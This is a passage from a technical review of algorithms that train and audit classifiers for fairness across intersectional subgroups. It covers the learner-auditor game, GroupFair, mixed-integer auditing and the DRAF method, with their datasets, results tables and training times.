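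This is agnostic learning, the problem of finding a good rule in a given class even though none may fit perfectly. Computer scientists had already shown that it is intractable in the worst case for rules that join conditions with "and", even if the rule only has to do slightly better than chance. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem for some populations. The same holds for groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes.

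The size weight causes much of this difficulty. Without it, the worst wildcard subgroup is always a cell, and the auditor can compute the rate of every occupied cell in one pass through the records, since there are never more occupied cells than records. With the weight, the worst group may have any order, so the auditor has to search all the combinations.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable on ordinary data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for both the learner and the auditor, and trained a classifier on the Communities and Crime data to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The learner used 122 features. The auditor considered weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race, and compared false-positive rates.

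Most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of about 21% with no violation that the auditor could detect to an error of about 12% with a size-weighted violation of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error of 30%. These figures come from the training data, so they describe the trade-off but not performance on new communities. The theory also guarantees little at the penalty cap used, C = 10, because the violation could exceed γ by about 0.1, more than three times the largest γ tested. In practice, the violation in most runs settled near the chosen γ, as far as the regression-based auditor could detect.

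### Training times in 2020

Yang and colleagues compared GroupFair with other methods on four small datasets: 1,994 communities with 12 protected attributes, 2,020 people from the Adult census data with seven, 1,000 German credit applicants with three, and 1,823 law students with three. They trained classifiers for independent groups and for wildcard subgroups weighted by size. They didn't train for intersectional groups alone because most combinations of attributes were empty.

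For independent groups, both versions of GroupFair had a much better balance of error and fairness than a simple penalty on differences in average predictions. The plug-in version broke the fairness limit more often on test data, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to errors in its estimated probabilities. For wildcard subgroups, GroupFair and the learner-auditor game performed about equally well. The average training times, in seconds, were:

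| Groups and data | GroupFair, weighted | GroupFair, plug-in | Simple penalty | Learner-auditor game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, Communities and Crime | 684.4 | 11.5 | 75.4 | – |
| Independent, Adult | 424.0 | 8.5 | 87.4 | – |
| Independent, German credit | 187.0 | 4.4 | 35.2 | – |
| Independent, law school | 68.6 | 3.8 | 68.0 | – |
| Wildcard, Adult | 817.0 | 699.8 | – | 2,213.7 |
| Wildcard, German credit | 40.4 | 13.0 | – | 821.5 |
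| Wildcard, law school | 49.4 | 17.7 | – | 1,674.4 |

Both versions of GroupFair were 20 to 95 times as fast as the game on the German and law-school data, but only about three times as fast on Adult. Yang and colleagues' statement that they were one to two orders of magnitude faster is therefore incorrect for Adult.

The number of subgroups probably explains much of the difference, because GroupFair listed in advance every wildcard subgroup that occurred in the data. Three binary attributes give 27 patterns, while seven give up to 2,187. Moving from independent groups to wildcard subgroups made the plug-in version about 82 times slower on Adult but only three to five times slower on the two datasets with three attributes. The wildcard comparison omits Communities and Crime, whose 12 attributes would give 531,441 patterns. The experiment therefore shows that listing the groups is efficient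 when there are few attributes, a case the game was not designed for.

### Adding constraints only when they matter

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) replaces the auditor's regression with an exact search for the group with the largest violation. The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether a condition is part of a group's definition. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no group has a larger violation than the one it found.

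The same kind of solver trains the classifier. It begins with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, it searches for a group whose violation exceeds γ. If there is one, it adds a constraint for that group and continues. The criterion is the size-weighted one for false-positive rates over all wildcard subgroups. A handful of constraints was usually enough on five datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey for California:

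| Task | Protected attributes | Wildcard subgroups | Average number of constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

No run needed more than 47 constraints, even when the experiments used the wider class of weighted-sum groups. Once the violations for the few worst groups are within the limit γ, those for the other groups usually are too.

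In experiments on samples of 50,000 people, the solver consistently found weighted-sum groups with notably larger violations than those found by the regression-based auditor of Kearns and colleagues. A classifier can therefore seem to satisfy γ only because the auditor missed the group with the largest violation.

The fairness limit γ was 0.01 for four tasks and 0.005 for mobility. Each run used 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifiers trained with the solver met the limit almost exactly on the training data and mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit on the test data. They were only slightly less accurate than a classifier trained without a fairness constraint. On public health coverage, the learner-auditor game had lower accuracy and also exceeded the limit on its training data.

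The exact search takes a lot of computing time. Each run had up to four hours to train a linear classifier, one of the simplest models. With rule sets of three terms, the solver sometimes failed to find a classifier that performed well. Searching for an unfair group is easier than training. For wildcard subgroups, ten minutes on 50,000 people gave the same results as the full time limit of nearly three hours. A bank could therefore train its classifier by another method and use the solver to audit it.

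### One discriminator for many groups

Kim and colleagues (2026) start from adversarial training, in which a second model, the discriminator, is trained to predict from a person's score whether that person belongs to a group. If it can't do better than chance, the scores have the same distribution inside and outside the group. This is stricter than requiring equal selection rates at one cut-off, because it makes them equal at every cut-off. Normally each group needs its own discriminator, which is impractical when there are many groups.

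Their algorithm, DRAF, uses one discriminator for the whole list:

1. Give each person a code for every group on the list, 1 for members and −1 for everybody else.
2. Multiply the codes by a set of weights and add them up, so that each person has a single number.
3. Train the discriminator to predict this number from the classifier's score, and adjust the weights to make the two as closely related as possible.
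4. Adjust the classifier to reduce its prediction error plus a penalty for that relationship, then return to step 2.

All the weight can go to a single group, so the strongest relationship over all possible weights is at least as large as the worst group's disparity. A small penalty therefore guarantees a small disparity for every group on the list. On the CivilComments data, nearly all the weight ended up on one group as training went on. DRAF then works much like the auditor in the learner-auditor game, but it reaches the worst group through small adjustments, without a separate search.

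The list contains every group defined by one or two attributes and every cell above a minimum size. Kim and colleagues compared DRAF with marginal-only training, which penalises differences on each attribute separately, and with cell-only training, which penalises the largest size-weighted violation among the cells. They call the cell-only method GerryFair, after the software by Kearns and colleagues, which they rewrote because the public version doesn't support demographic parity. The original method searches a much wider class of groups, so the comparison is evidence about cell-only training and not about the original GerryFair.

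The results, averaged over five random splits, depended on how full the cells were:

- **Adult and Dutch census** (4 and 2 attributes): all three methods performed similarly, with a slight advantage for marginal-only training on the Adult test data.
- **CivilComments** (3 attributes): marginal-only training did worse on the cells. Cell-only training did slightly worse on single attributes when the fairness requirement was strict.
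- **Communities and Crime** (18 attributes, nearly all cells tiny): DRAF did better than marginal-only training on both single attributes and cells, and better than cell-only training on single attributes.

To test whether small cells were the reason, Kim and colleagues reduced the five smallest cells of Adult to between 46 and 60 people each. DRAF then had an advantage on Adult too, mainly at strict levels of fairness. All these scores weight groups by size, so the choice of measure explains some of DRAF's advantage on single attributes over cell-only training.

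Kim and colleagues also adapted DRAF to equalized odds and compared it on Adult with FairICP, a method designed for that criterion. The table gives the largest size-weighted disparities in true-positive and false-positive rates:

| Classifier | Accuracy | True-positive, single attributes | False-positive, single attributes | True-positive, cells | False-positive, cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
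| No fairness constraint | 85.5% | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| DRAF | 80.4% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

At the same accuracy, DRAF had smaller disparities on all four measures. Either method cost about five percentage points of accuracy.

Leaving the one-attribute groups off DRAF's list could worsen parity on single attributes, but the effect differed between datasets. On CivilComments, the selection rates of one-attribute groups stayed similar unless the requirement was strict, but their score distributions differed much more. On Communities and Crime, the trade-off became hard to control because disparity on single attributes dropped suddenly as the penalty grew, and no setting produced a moderate level of disparity. On Adult, including the two-attribute groups didn't worsen parity on single attributes or cells, so Kim and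 colleagues recommend keeping them unless training becomes unstable.

The larger groups also let DRAF use incomplete records. If a woman's marital status is missing, she can't be assigned to a cell, but she still counts as a woman and as a member of her other groups that don't depend on marital status. DRAF sets her code to zero only for the groups that do. With 1% of marital statuses missing from Adult, DRAF balanced accuracy and fairness better than cell-only training, which had to discard the incomplete records.

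Kim and colleagues measured running time on artificial data for 65,536 people with randomly assigned attributes. Training was 5% slower with 2¹² cells than with 2⁴, and 27% slower with 2¹⁴. At 2¹⁴ cells, the average cell has only four people, and even the lowest minimum size in their main experiments, 0.1% of the records, would exclude cells with fewer than 66. With that minimum and 14 attributes, the list would consist almost entirely of the 392 groups defined by one or two attributes, so the shortage of data would limit the list before running time did.
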